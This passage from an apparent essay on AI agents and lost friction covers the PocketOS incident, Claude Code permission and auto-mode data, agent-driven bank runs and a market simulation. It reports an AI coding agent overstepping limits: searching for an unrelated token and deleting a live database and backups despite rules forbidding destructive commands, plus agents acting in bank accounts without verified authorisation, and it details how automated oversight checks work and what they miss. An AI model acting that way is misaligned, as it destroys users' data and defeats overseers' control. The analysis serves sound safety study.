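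Amazon had already faced a similar dispute over an AWS disruption in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a senior AWS employee who called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to Amazon, the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The company blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same problem could occur with any tool or with manual work. It then required peer review for access to live systems.

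Excessive permissions are an old problem, but they do harm only when used. An agent looking for a way past an obstacle may use permissions that a person would never think to try.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. It kept its live database with Railway, which runs other companies' software. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what followed.

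1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
2. It searched for an access token, a digital key that lets a program use Railway's API, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.
3. It sent Railway a single command with the token. The volume turned out to hold the live data.

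The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Nobody at PocketOS had built a connection between the agent and Railway's deletion command. The token in the file had far more power than its purpose required, but this had been harmless because a person working on a test system was unlikely to go looking for it. In Surden's terms, that unlikelihood was a latent constraint, and the agent removed it without anyone noticing that it had existed. Set-up friction fell in this incident because the agent found the token, wrote the command and made the connection itself within one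 task.

PocketOS's written project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has described a similar failure, in which an agent that should upgrade a database fixates on deleting and recreating it. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Brandwine got much better results by explaining to agents why an action would cause an outage than by just forbidding it. A good explanation may make agents less likely to attempt destructive commands, but it cannot undo one that has already run.

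### A delay for people but not for programs

Railway's dashboard had several checks that its API lacked. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident, explains that a person deleting a volume through the dashboard had to be an administrator and provide a second login factor if the account used one. Railway then emailed the administrators and gave them 48 hours to cancel. If a program sent the same request through the API with a valid token, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently.

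The difference made some sense when only ordinary scripts used the API. Somebody had decided in advance what a script should delete, and a script cannot respond to a confirmation prompt. An agent uses the same route but chooses what to delete while it runs, so it makes the kind of decision that Railway designed the dashboard's checks for.

People could make the same mistake through the API. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the API to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API bypassed it. Railway therefore knew about the gap. The flaw did not depend on AI, but agents added another way to trigger it.

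Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that after the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion through the API. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message or email.

A confirmation could have prevented the outage if the person receiving it had read it properly. The delay lets the outage happen but makes it reversible, and it only requires somebody to notice in time. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. That might not be long enough for an archive that nobody opens for weeks. A delay on deletion also doesn't help when an agent overwrites good records with bad ones.

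Crane also complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the process for creating tokens steered people towards the broadest kind. The Daily WTF pointed out that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token created to change a live site's address could still delete its data. A narrower token would have limited how much the agent could reach, but might not have saved this database.

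### How people answer permission requests

Crane's proposal relies on people paying attention when a program asks for permission. Anthropic's agent Claude Code normally asked before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

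Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. To find out how people respond to unsafe ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

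Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to an automated check, a second AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions. The check blocked 89 per cent of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent, and would have interrupted people as often as before.

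However, the testers had less to lose than ordinary users. They worked in an artificial environment, on code that was not theirs, and knew they were being evaluated. An engineer protecting a company's only database might read more carefully. Anthropic also wants customers to let its agents run for longer. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

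Real users also switch off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. People learn to get rid of frequent requests, as they did with the pop-ups at Citigroup.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people engage with an agent's requests when those requests are rare and concern something they care about.

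Amazon has its own doubts about approval requests. Brandwine told The Register (*Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*) that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine would reserve human approval for cases that absolutely need it. Hembree notes that Amazon profits when customers run thousands of agents without waiting for human approval, although this does not make the argument wrong.

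The interview appeared in June, around when the 90-day reset was due to end. The two positions can be reconciled, because the reset asked a second engineer to judge a finished change to an important system, while Brandwine was talking about approving one agent action after another. But the second engineer will face the same problem if AI produces finished changes often enough.

### Automated approval

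Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for most Claude Code customers in August. Edits inside the current project and actions that only read data skip the check. For anything riskier, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot sway its decision. A quick first pass flags potentially dangerous actions, and a slower second pass examines them.

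A blocked agent has to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. This works like a circuit breaker, except that it restores human approval instead of stopping all activity.

The check interrupts much less than a person would. In a trial on 10,000 real actions by agents used by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to erase the work's history.

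In March, Anthropic described what auto mode should block, including an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens. A month later, the PocketOS agent did almost exactly that, but PocketOS was using Cursor, so Anthropic's check did not apply.

Results from actual use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

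A better check can also encourage people to give agents more work. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the automated check let through 116. If those rates held in real work, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as manual approval did. That is a large margin, but Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work unattended for hours. A shared check also repeats its mistakes for every customer, whereas a dangerous command that one tired engineer approves may be caught by the next.

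Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its March article, it said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

### More changes for the same reviewers

With automatic approval, people review finished work rather than individual commands. The car-software company Nuro, for example, runs agents overnight and has people check the results in the morning. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

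Suppose a team's reviewers can properly read 100 changes a day and currently receive 90. If submissions rise by 25 per cent, they receive about 112. Either the queue grows by 12 a day, or the reviewers spend 11 per cent less time on each change. Under a second-approval rule, every change needs two reviewers, so the same team can handle only 50 a day. Amazon could probably manage this for 335 critical systems over 90 days, but applying the rule everywhere would require many more reviewers or much slower releases.

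Amazon's own incentives may add to the volume of code changes to review. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published an October memo telling engineers that "AI will be at the center of software engineering practice". The memo urged them to judge work by its long-term results and called measures such as the number of code changes or the amount of AI use deeply flawed. But it also said that these measures correlate well with the results that matter, and predicted that they would for some time. If managers reward the number of changes, reviewers will receive more of them, whatever happens to their quality.

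AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for customers building agents, recommends sorting actions by risk. An agent should pause only where a person's judgement could change the outcome, and the reviewer should get enough context and a set time in which to decide. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult. PocketOS's agent was working on a test system, so a rule based only on the assigned task would have classed the job as low risk.

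According to Hembree, Brandwine's alternative is to give every agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and to record which person it is acting for. The record helps people reconstruct a failure but does not prevent one. The separate identity can help prevent one, because it lets a service treat agents differently from scripts. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API received only a valid token, so it could not distinguish the agent's request from one sent by a script that somebody had written and tested.

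## Bank deposits when AI agents can move money

Banks share Railway's problem, because when an AI agent signs in with a customer's username and password, the bank sees only a valid login. The agent can then do almost anything the customer could. A hasty transfer costs that customer money, and enough of them in a single day can close a bank. No bank appears to have failed this way yet, so the concern about agents rests on forecasts. There is much better evidence that deposits can leave quickly. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in March 2023, when people were still ordering the transfers themselves.

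### How a run works

A bank promises to repay depositors whenever they ask, but lends out most of their money for years. This works because few depositors want their money on any given day. If many do, the bank has to sell long-term loans or bonds early, usually for less than they would eventually repay.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $20 million in cash and $88 million in bonds, which will repay in full when they mature but would fetch only 85 cents on the dollar today. If the depositors stay, the bank can repay them all and its owners keep $8 million. If they all leave at once, it raises

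20 + 0.85 × 88 = $94.8 million

and the last people in the queue lose $5.2 million. The dividing line is at about $65 million of withdrawals. Up to that point, the bonds the bank still holds will cover the deposits that remain. Beyond it, they won't.

Each depositor does best by doing what most others do, whether that is keeping money in the bank or withdrawing it. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analysed this problem in 1983. Because the bank pays in the order that requests arrive, anyone who suspects a run has reason to withdraw early. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw too, so withdrawals can compound.

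### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its customers were spending their cash or moving it somewhere that paid interest. Total deposits fell from $198 billion in March 2022 to $173 billion in December, and deposits that earned no interest fell from $126 billion to $81 billion over the whole year.

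On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Investment funds told their start-ups to withdraw their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and requested about $100 billion more for Friday, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning.

The economist Jonathan Rose compared this with earlier runs in a 2023 article for the St. Louis Fed.

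| Run | Share of deposits | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30 per cent | 10 days | 3 per cent |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10 per cent | 16 days | 0.6 per cent |
| SVB, withdrawn on 9 March 2023 | 25 per cent | 1 day | 25 per cent |
| SVB, queued for 10 March 2023 | 60 per cent | 1 day | 60 per cent |

Large transfers mostly stop overnight, and this friction helped by keeping the $100 billion in the bank until regulators arrived. The weekend gave officials two days to prepare a guarantee of all SVB's deposits, which they announced on Sunday evening. Nobody had chosen the payment system's hours as a defence against runs. Newer systems such as FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in July 2023, work day and night.

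Friction also slowed SVB's emergency borrowing, so customers could withdraw money faster than the bank could replace it. A bank in trouble can borrow from the Federal Reserve if it pledges bonds as collateral. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Governor Michael Barr, found that SVB had little collateral in place there, had not run test transactions in 2022, and could not quickly move its bonds from the institutions that held them.

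### Fast transfers or nervous depositors

SVB's customers could move millions from a phone, but the bank was also unusual in ways that help explain the run. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were above that limit or otherwise uninsured. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. Many customers also shared the same investors, so one warning could reach hundreds of companies within an hour.

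The run on Continental Illinois suggests that large institutional depositors can move quickly without apps. In 1984 they sent their money out by electronic transfer, and the bank lost deposits five times as fast as Washington Mutual did 24 years later, when ordinary households could bank online. Marco Cipriani and colleagues at the New York Fed used payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. They traced the runs mainly to large depositors and to weaknesses in the banks themselves. Nearly every American bank offered online transfers that month, so fast transfers alone cannot explain why only those 22 suffered runs.

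Technology still had some effect. Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales found in 2023 that when interest rates rise, deposits leave banks with good digital services faster than they leave other banks, which they call a "bank walk". SVB lost deposits this way in 2022, which was part of the reason it sold the bonds and alarmed depositors.

The two effects are hard to separate completely. Efraim Benmelech and colleagues found that banks with few branches for their size did worse in March 2023, but those banks had also attracted more uninsured deposits. J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks discussed heavily on Twitter lost more of their share value, particularly if they had many uninsured deposits and large losses on bonds. Quick communication seems to have hurt weak banks while having little effect on sound ones.

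Agents would change the behaviour of households most, because a company with $50 million in the bank usually has somebody watching the money already, while a household with $8,000 does not. But the household's deposit is insured, so it has little reason to panic. Small firms that hold more than the insured limit and employ no treasurer are the group most like Silicon Valley Bank's customers, and an agent could make them as alert as a large company.

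### Barr's warning

Barr described the danger in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Customers once had to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. According to a summary of the speech in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), this could shorten a bank run to minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for supervisors to step in.

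If 1 per cent of deposits leave in the first wave and each wave is twice as large as the one before, the fifth wave brings the total to 31 per cent, more than SVB lost on the first day of its run. The fifth wave comes eight hours after the first if people need two hours to hear the news, confer and log in, but only four minutes after it if agents need one minute. The economist Simon Johnson told a House subcommittee that once agents spot a weakness, "it'll be seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

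Speed matters much less if each wave of withdrawals is smaller than the last, and agents could make the waves grow or shrink. An agent that checks the insurance limit before acting would leave most household money where it is. But Barr also warned that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, which could spread the effects of a shared flaw or manipulated information further. The same would apply to depositors, so if one popular assistant acted on a false report, it could move money out of a million accounts.

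Barr said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts. 信報 reported that the actions were unauthorised, whereas EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026) describes them as lacking verifiable authorisation, or any confirmation that they matched the customer's instructions. The second version is more plausible, because a bank that sees only a login often can't tell what the customer asked the agent to do.

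Earlier reporting supports that reading. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that the agents had generally entered with the customer's permission and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some had also contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users. These claims came from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley denied having seen rogue agents on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

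Barr named three kinds of safeguard: checking that the customer has agreed to the specific action, technical controls on what an agent can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Those constraints are the hardest to apply to a bank run. If a bank really is failing, an agent serves an uninsured customer best by withdrawing the money before other depositors do, so leaving it there for the good of the banking system would work against the customer.

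### What holds deposits in place today

In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that other experts think such a run is possible but unlikely soon, because technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way of an agent moving everyone's deposits. The agent most people had in mind was Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. On this view, integration friction still acts as a brake on agents moving deposits.

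Part of the brake is now deliberate. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log into accounts or make transactions, and that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords but supports data sharing through approved services. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let outside AI models read balances and research through an MCP server, but not transfer money. These arrangements remove the set-up friction for reading data but keep it for moving money.

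Controls on AI agents depend on recognising them, which banks find difficult. In June, experts quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. An agent with the customer's password could still pretend to be a person, unless banks gave agents that identify themselves enough access to make pretending pointless.

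The law may also weaken the brake. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) says financial officials are asking how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* says lawyers expect lawsuits as banks shut agents out. Customers who lose interest income because their bank refused their chosen agent might well sue.

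Inertia could be the weaker part of what keeps deposits at a bank. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, called the fear of losing deposits to agents completely exaggerated. He reasoned that accounts with higher rates have existed for years and anyone can switch quickly online. That is true, so technical difficulty was never the main thing keeping these deposits in place. People stayed because comparing rates and opening accounts is tedious, and an agent can do both for them. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, judges the warnings premature, though not by much.

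### What the brake costs depositors

Scharf was answering warnings that deposits could drain more slowly than in a panic. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in September that assistants could move household cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1 per cent on average, into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* uses the word "run" in its title, but depositors in this scenario don't fear that a bank will fail, so it is closer to the bank walk. Apollo sells investments that compete with deposits for people's savings, so it has an interest in the idea.

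At those rates, a household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year but could earn $330 to $500. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports that paying 3 per cent on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

Depositors would not gain the full $47 billion. Much of the money is in accounts that people and companies use for wages and bills, and some of it has to stay there. Banks also provide payment services in exchange for free deposits, and could start charging for those services. But the sum is still large enough to explain why both sides care. The restrictions protect customers from rogue agents, but also protect the banks' cheapest source of funds. Bank executives have raised both concerns with regulators.

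JPMorgan is planning its own tool, Smart Cash, to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). It would give customers some of the interest they miss by leaving money in checking accounts, but it would keep them at JPMorgan and wouldn't help those who wanted to leave.

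A slow outflow of deposits can still become a panic. If a bank has to replace interest-free deposits with expensive ones while its old bonds pay little, its losses may frighten uninsured depositors, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. The friction therefore protects banks that made long-term loans at low rates, but savers pay for this protection in lost interest without having agreed to it.

### Slowing a run or removing the reason for it

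| Measure | Effect on speed | Effect on the reason to run |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each transfer | Slows agents to human pace | None |
| Limits on amounts | Slows large depositors most | None, and may encourage people to start early |
| Short delays | Postpones the outflow | None, and may encourage people to start early |
| Deposit insurance | No direct effect | Removes it for insured deposits |
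| Central-bank lending | No direct effect | Reduces it at banks that are sound but short of cash |

Requiring a customer's consent before an agent moves money would stop the agent from emptying an account because it misread a headline, provided the customer reads the request. It would do less in a real panic, when the customer wants to withdraw. People ordered the $42 billion of withdrawals from SVB in March 2023, so requiring consent would only slow a run to that pace, which was already too fast for the bank. Scalable Capital, a German bank that opened its platform to AI assistants in August, goes further by requiring customers to approve each trade and barring the assistants from making payments or withdrawals.

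Limits on withdrawal amounts work best against a few large depositors. For example, a bank might have 2 million household accounts averaging $15,000, or $30 billion in total, and 20,000 company accounts averaging $3.5 million, or $70 billion. With a limit of $10,000 per account per day, the companies could withdraw at most $0.2 billion on the first day, but the households could withdraw up to $20 billion. Such a limit would have stopped SVB's customers, but it would hardly slow a million agents acting together, and it would keep the companies from paying their staff. A lower limit on only the transfers that agents start would avoid the payroll problem, if the bank could recognise those transfers.

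A cap on the bank's total outflow would work whatever the mix of depositors, but it encourages them to rush to withdraw before the cap is reached, much as traders rush to trade before a halt. Money-market funds, which many savers use like bank accounts, have faced a similar problem. From 2014, American rules let certain funds suspend withdrawals or charge a fee once their easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of their total. Lei Li and colleagues found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were approaching that level. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions in 2023.

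A short delay has the same weakness if customers expect it to grow longer. The value of a delay depends on what the bank does with the time. SVB had a night before $100 billion was due to leave, but it could not use that time to borrow because its bonds were held in the wrong place. If a bank has arranged its borrowing beforehand, even an hour may be enough. A delay could also let a customer whose agent acted on a false rumour cancel the transfer before it left.

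Deposit insurance works however quickly agents can move money, because moving insured money doesn't make it safer. It failed to calm SVB's depositors because it covered so few of the deposits. In May 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the scheme, favoured higher limits for the accounts that businesses use for payments. The usual objection is that insured customers stop caring how their bank invests, so banks take more risk. Insurance also calms only people who trust it. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied a 2001 run on an Indian bank and found that insurance was only partly effective.

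A company could fully insure $2 million by spreading it across eight banks, and services that do this already exist. If agents made this cheap and routine, fewer depositors would have a reason to run.

A central bank can cover the shortfall by lending against the bonds. In the earlier example, the bank could raise only $94.8 million by selling everything. If the central bank lends the full $88 million that the bonds will eventually repay, the bank has $108 million and can pay every depositor, so nobody gains by withdrawing first. If it lends only what the bonds would fetch today, the bank is still $5.2 million short. After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve opened a temporary programme that lent against bonds at face value. Lending on those terms can keep an insolvent bank open, which is why central banks normally lend less than the market price. For a run lasting minutes, the bank would also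 need to have placed the bonds with the central bank and agreed the loan in advance.

Neither insurance nor lending gives customers a reason to accept 0.1 per cent. If agents are only seeking a better rate, a bank can pay more or hold fewer long-term bonds. Albu quotes a consultant who also suggests loyalty programmes that tie customers' savings to the rates they pay on loans. These programmes would also be deliberate friction, but to protect the bank's margin.

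## A simulation of AI agents managing savings

No market has yet crashed while AI agents managed a large share of people's savings, so any estimate of what would happen has to come from a model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation to compare agents that check every client's investments daily with an adviser who holds the same opinions but reviews each client about once a month. The daily checks remove running friction, and the study then tests several deliberate frictions as replacements. It leaves out set-up friction, since every simulated agent can already trade.

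### How the model works

The simulated market consists of 20 large American shares and cash, and it advances one trading day at a time. Part of each day's return comes from stretches of actual daily returns from 1990 to 2022, about 20 days long on average, which the program strings together at random. The rest comes from the agents' own trades. Because the program tracks the two parts separately, Kohli can measure how much of a fall the agents caused.

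Each client's agent relies on one of five AI models. The most popular serves 80.5 per cent of clients, which was the leading provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. An agent's opinion of a stock combines a view common to all the models, a view specific to its own model, the client's circumstances and a tendency to expect recent trends to continue. The agent updates its plan only when the client talks to it. Ten per cent of clients talk to their agents after a day when the market hasn't moved, and 55 per cent do so after a move three times the typical size.

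Automatic risk rules run every day, whether or not the client talks to the agent. Half of the agents have a volatility target. For a client with 60 per cent of their savings in shares, the target is 12 per cent a year, so the rule halves the shareholding if recent prices put the portfolio's volatility at 24 per cent. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves the shareholding once the portfolio is 15 per cent below its peak and restores it when the gap narrows to 7.5 per cent. Like portfolio insurance in 1987, both rules make agents sell shares when the market is falling.

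The agents' sales lower prices according to a formula:

price effect = σ × √F

where σ is the share's current daily volatility and F is the amount that agents have sold and other investors have not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading. Other investors absorb 5 per cent of F each day. With σ at 1.2 per cent, unabsorbed sales of a quarter of a day's trading lower the price by 0.6 per cent, and a full day's trading lowers it by 1.2 per cent. Four times the selling only doubles the fall. Even so, small changes of plan matter if everyone makes them together. The simulated market trades its own value once a year, so savings worth 5 per cent of the market equal about twelve and a half days of trading. If the agents sold just 4 per cent of those savings at once, they would add half a day's trading to the selling side.

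### Monthly reviews and daily checks

The slow adviser reviews each client every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule, and applies the risk rules only during those reviews. Sudden interest from clients does not change the schedule.

When agents manage 1 per cent of the market, their trading causes a fall of more than 0.62 per cent in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. This threshold, Kohli's main measure, rises to 1.41 per cent when agents manage 5 per cent of the market and to 2.16 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. It is 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with the slow adviser, depending on the agents' share of the market.

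The staggered schedule explains much of the difference. When volatility jumps, all the agents with a volatility target can react the next day, but the slow adviser reaches only one client in 21. The weight of older data in the volatility estimate also halves about every 11 trading days, so the effect of a brief scare may fade before a client's review, in which case the adviser doesn't sell.

Part of the ratio reflects how suddenly prices fall rather than how far. If the slow adviser eventually sells as much as the agents, in equal amounts over 21 days, and σ stays the same, the formula gives a fall to the lowest price that is 79 per cent as large as if the adviser had sold everything in one day. The worst five-day fall is 46 per cent as large. A slower fall leaves more time to intervene, but savers may be nearly as badly off when prices reach their lowest point.

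The comparison also does not separate the effect of slowness from the effect of reviewing clients on different dates. Kohli did not simulate a monthly adviser who reviewed every client on the same day. That adviser would still sell in one block, only later, much as a nightly file passes on a whole day's errors at once. The benefit may therefore come more from the different dates than from the long wait. The estimate is imprecise too. With agents managing 5 per cent of the market, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, from three simulated histories, so the lower end of the range is barely above 1.

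### Brakes on the fast agents

Kohli then kept the daily checks and changed other things, running each version against the same price histories and clients.

| Change | Effect on extreme loss | Days on which the cap applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI models | 0 per cent (±5) | – |
| Much more personalised advice | +6 per cent (±3) | – |
| Trades spread over five days | −24 per cent (±6) | – |
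| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52 per cent (±6) | – |
| Cap on the agents' trading | −35 per cent (±4) | 14.6 per cent |
| Stricter cap | −59 per cent (±8) | 54.4 per cent |
| Spread trades, varied settings and the ordinary cap | −63 per cent (±4) | 0.7 per cent |

Varying the settings means giving agents different volatility targets, memories for past volatility and drawdown thresholds, so that they don't all sell at once. This cut the extreme loss by 65 per cent in a market where every agent had a volatility target. It made no clear difference where every agent had a drawdown rule, because differences between clients' portfolios already spread out the selling. A client with 90 per cent in shares is down 15 per cent when the market has fallen about 17 per cent, while a client with 30 per cent in shares is down that much only after the market has fallen 50 per cent.

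Spreading trades over five days worked better for drawdown rules (a 34 per cent cut) than for volatility targets (19 per cent). A drawdown rule triggers one large sale, and selling in stages lets other investors absorb some of it before it pushes more clients over their thresholds. Volatility targets react mainly to turbulence that the agents did not cause, which slower selling cannot calm. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, with slow selling for volatility targets and varied thresholds for drawdown rules. Staging also reduced annual trading volume by roughly 40 per cent, presumably because agents abandoned some trades when conditions changed partway through.

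The cap is a rate limit on agents as a group. Once their trading in a day passes 20 per cent of normal volume, it holds them to 10 per cent, while everyone else trades freely. Used alone, the cap takes effect on about one day in seven, and the stricter version on more than half of all days. With the other two brakes in place, the cap hardly ever takes effect.

Two simplifications probably make the cap look more effective than it would be in practice. Trading volume in the model stays in proportion to the market's value, so the cap doesn't move. A real cap based on current volume could loosen when trading surges, as the selling algorithm's limit did in 2010. The simulated agents also cannot foresee the cap, which rules out the magnet effect.

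Extreme losses were about 32 to 47 per cent smaller with the monthly adviser than with the fast agents, and 63 per cent smaller with the three brakes combined. The margins of error are too wide to be certain that the brakes do better than the monthly adviser, but they at least appear to match the old friction while still letting agents check each client every day. The brakes caused no measurable drop in clients' returns or increase in their risk.

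### Why more AI models made no difference

Reliance on a few AI models was one of Barr's concerns. Kohli calculates how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to:

independent opinions = 1 / [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × H)]

Here 0.6 is the share of variation in opinions that comes from the AI models rather than from clients' circumstances, 0.48 is the part of that variation common to all models, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. At today's chatbot shares, H is 0.66 and the formula gives about 2.0, however many clients there are. With ten equal providers the result would rise only to about 3.1, and it could not exceed 3.5 with any number of providers.

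More providers would have done little to reduce market-wide selling, even if their models had disagreed more. That selling comes from the risk rules, which respond to price data in the same way whichever model the client uses. When an agent rates a share poorly, it mostly sells it to buy another, which moves those two prices but takes little money out of the market.

More personalised advice even made the extreme loss slightly larger. When clients agree, their trades have already pushed some share prices down, and under the square-root formula, further sales of those shares move the price less. When clients disagree, their trades cancel out, so the sales required by the risk rules start from undisturbed prices and move them more. This result depends on the formula, and it largely disappeared when Kohli assumed that price effects grow in direct proportion to sales.

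Model diversity did help when one provider made a mistake. Kohli fed the agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent when the information reached only the dominant provider's clients, about 80 per cent of the total, but by 0.19 per cent when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers. As with the wrong price sent to ten systems, the damage depended on how many received the error. Diversity did not help when the false information reached every provider, but the three brakes roughly halved the fall, from 1.22 to 0.64 per cent.

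### Which assumptions drive the results

Kohli worked alone, using Anthropic's Claude to help build the software and draft the text, and released the code and raw results so other researchers can change the assumptions. The most important assumption is the strength of the price effect. Halving it gave an extreme loss of 0.93 per cent, while raising it by half gave 3.09 per cent. The percentage cut from the three brakes was much steadier, at 59 to 70 per cent across 14 variations. The comparison with the monthly adviser is the most relevant to lost friction, but it is less tested because Kohli did not repeat it under these variations.

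The model can also break down. In one variation, other investors became less willing to buy as turbulence grew. When Kohli strengthened this effect, prices collapsed without limit in one of three simulated histories, but all three stayed stable with the brakes on.

Replays of real crises suggest that constant monitoring is most dangerous in a sudden crash. With agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the 2020 crash was 8.58 percentage points deeper than the actual fall of 39.7 per cent in the same shares. The brakes reduced the extra fall to 2.52 points, give or take 2.63. In the longer decline of 2008, the agents reduced the maximum fall by 1.48 points, because they sold early and had begun buying back before the market reached its lowest point.

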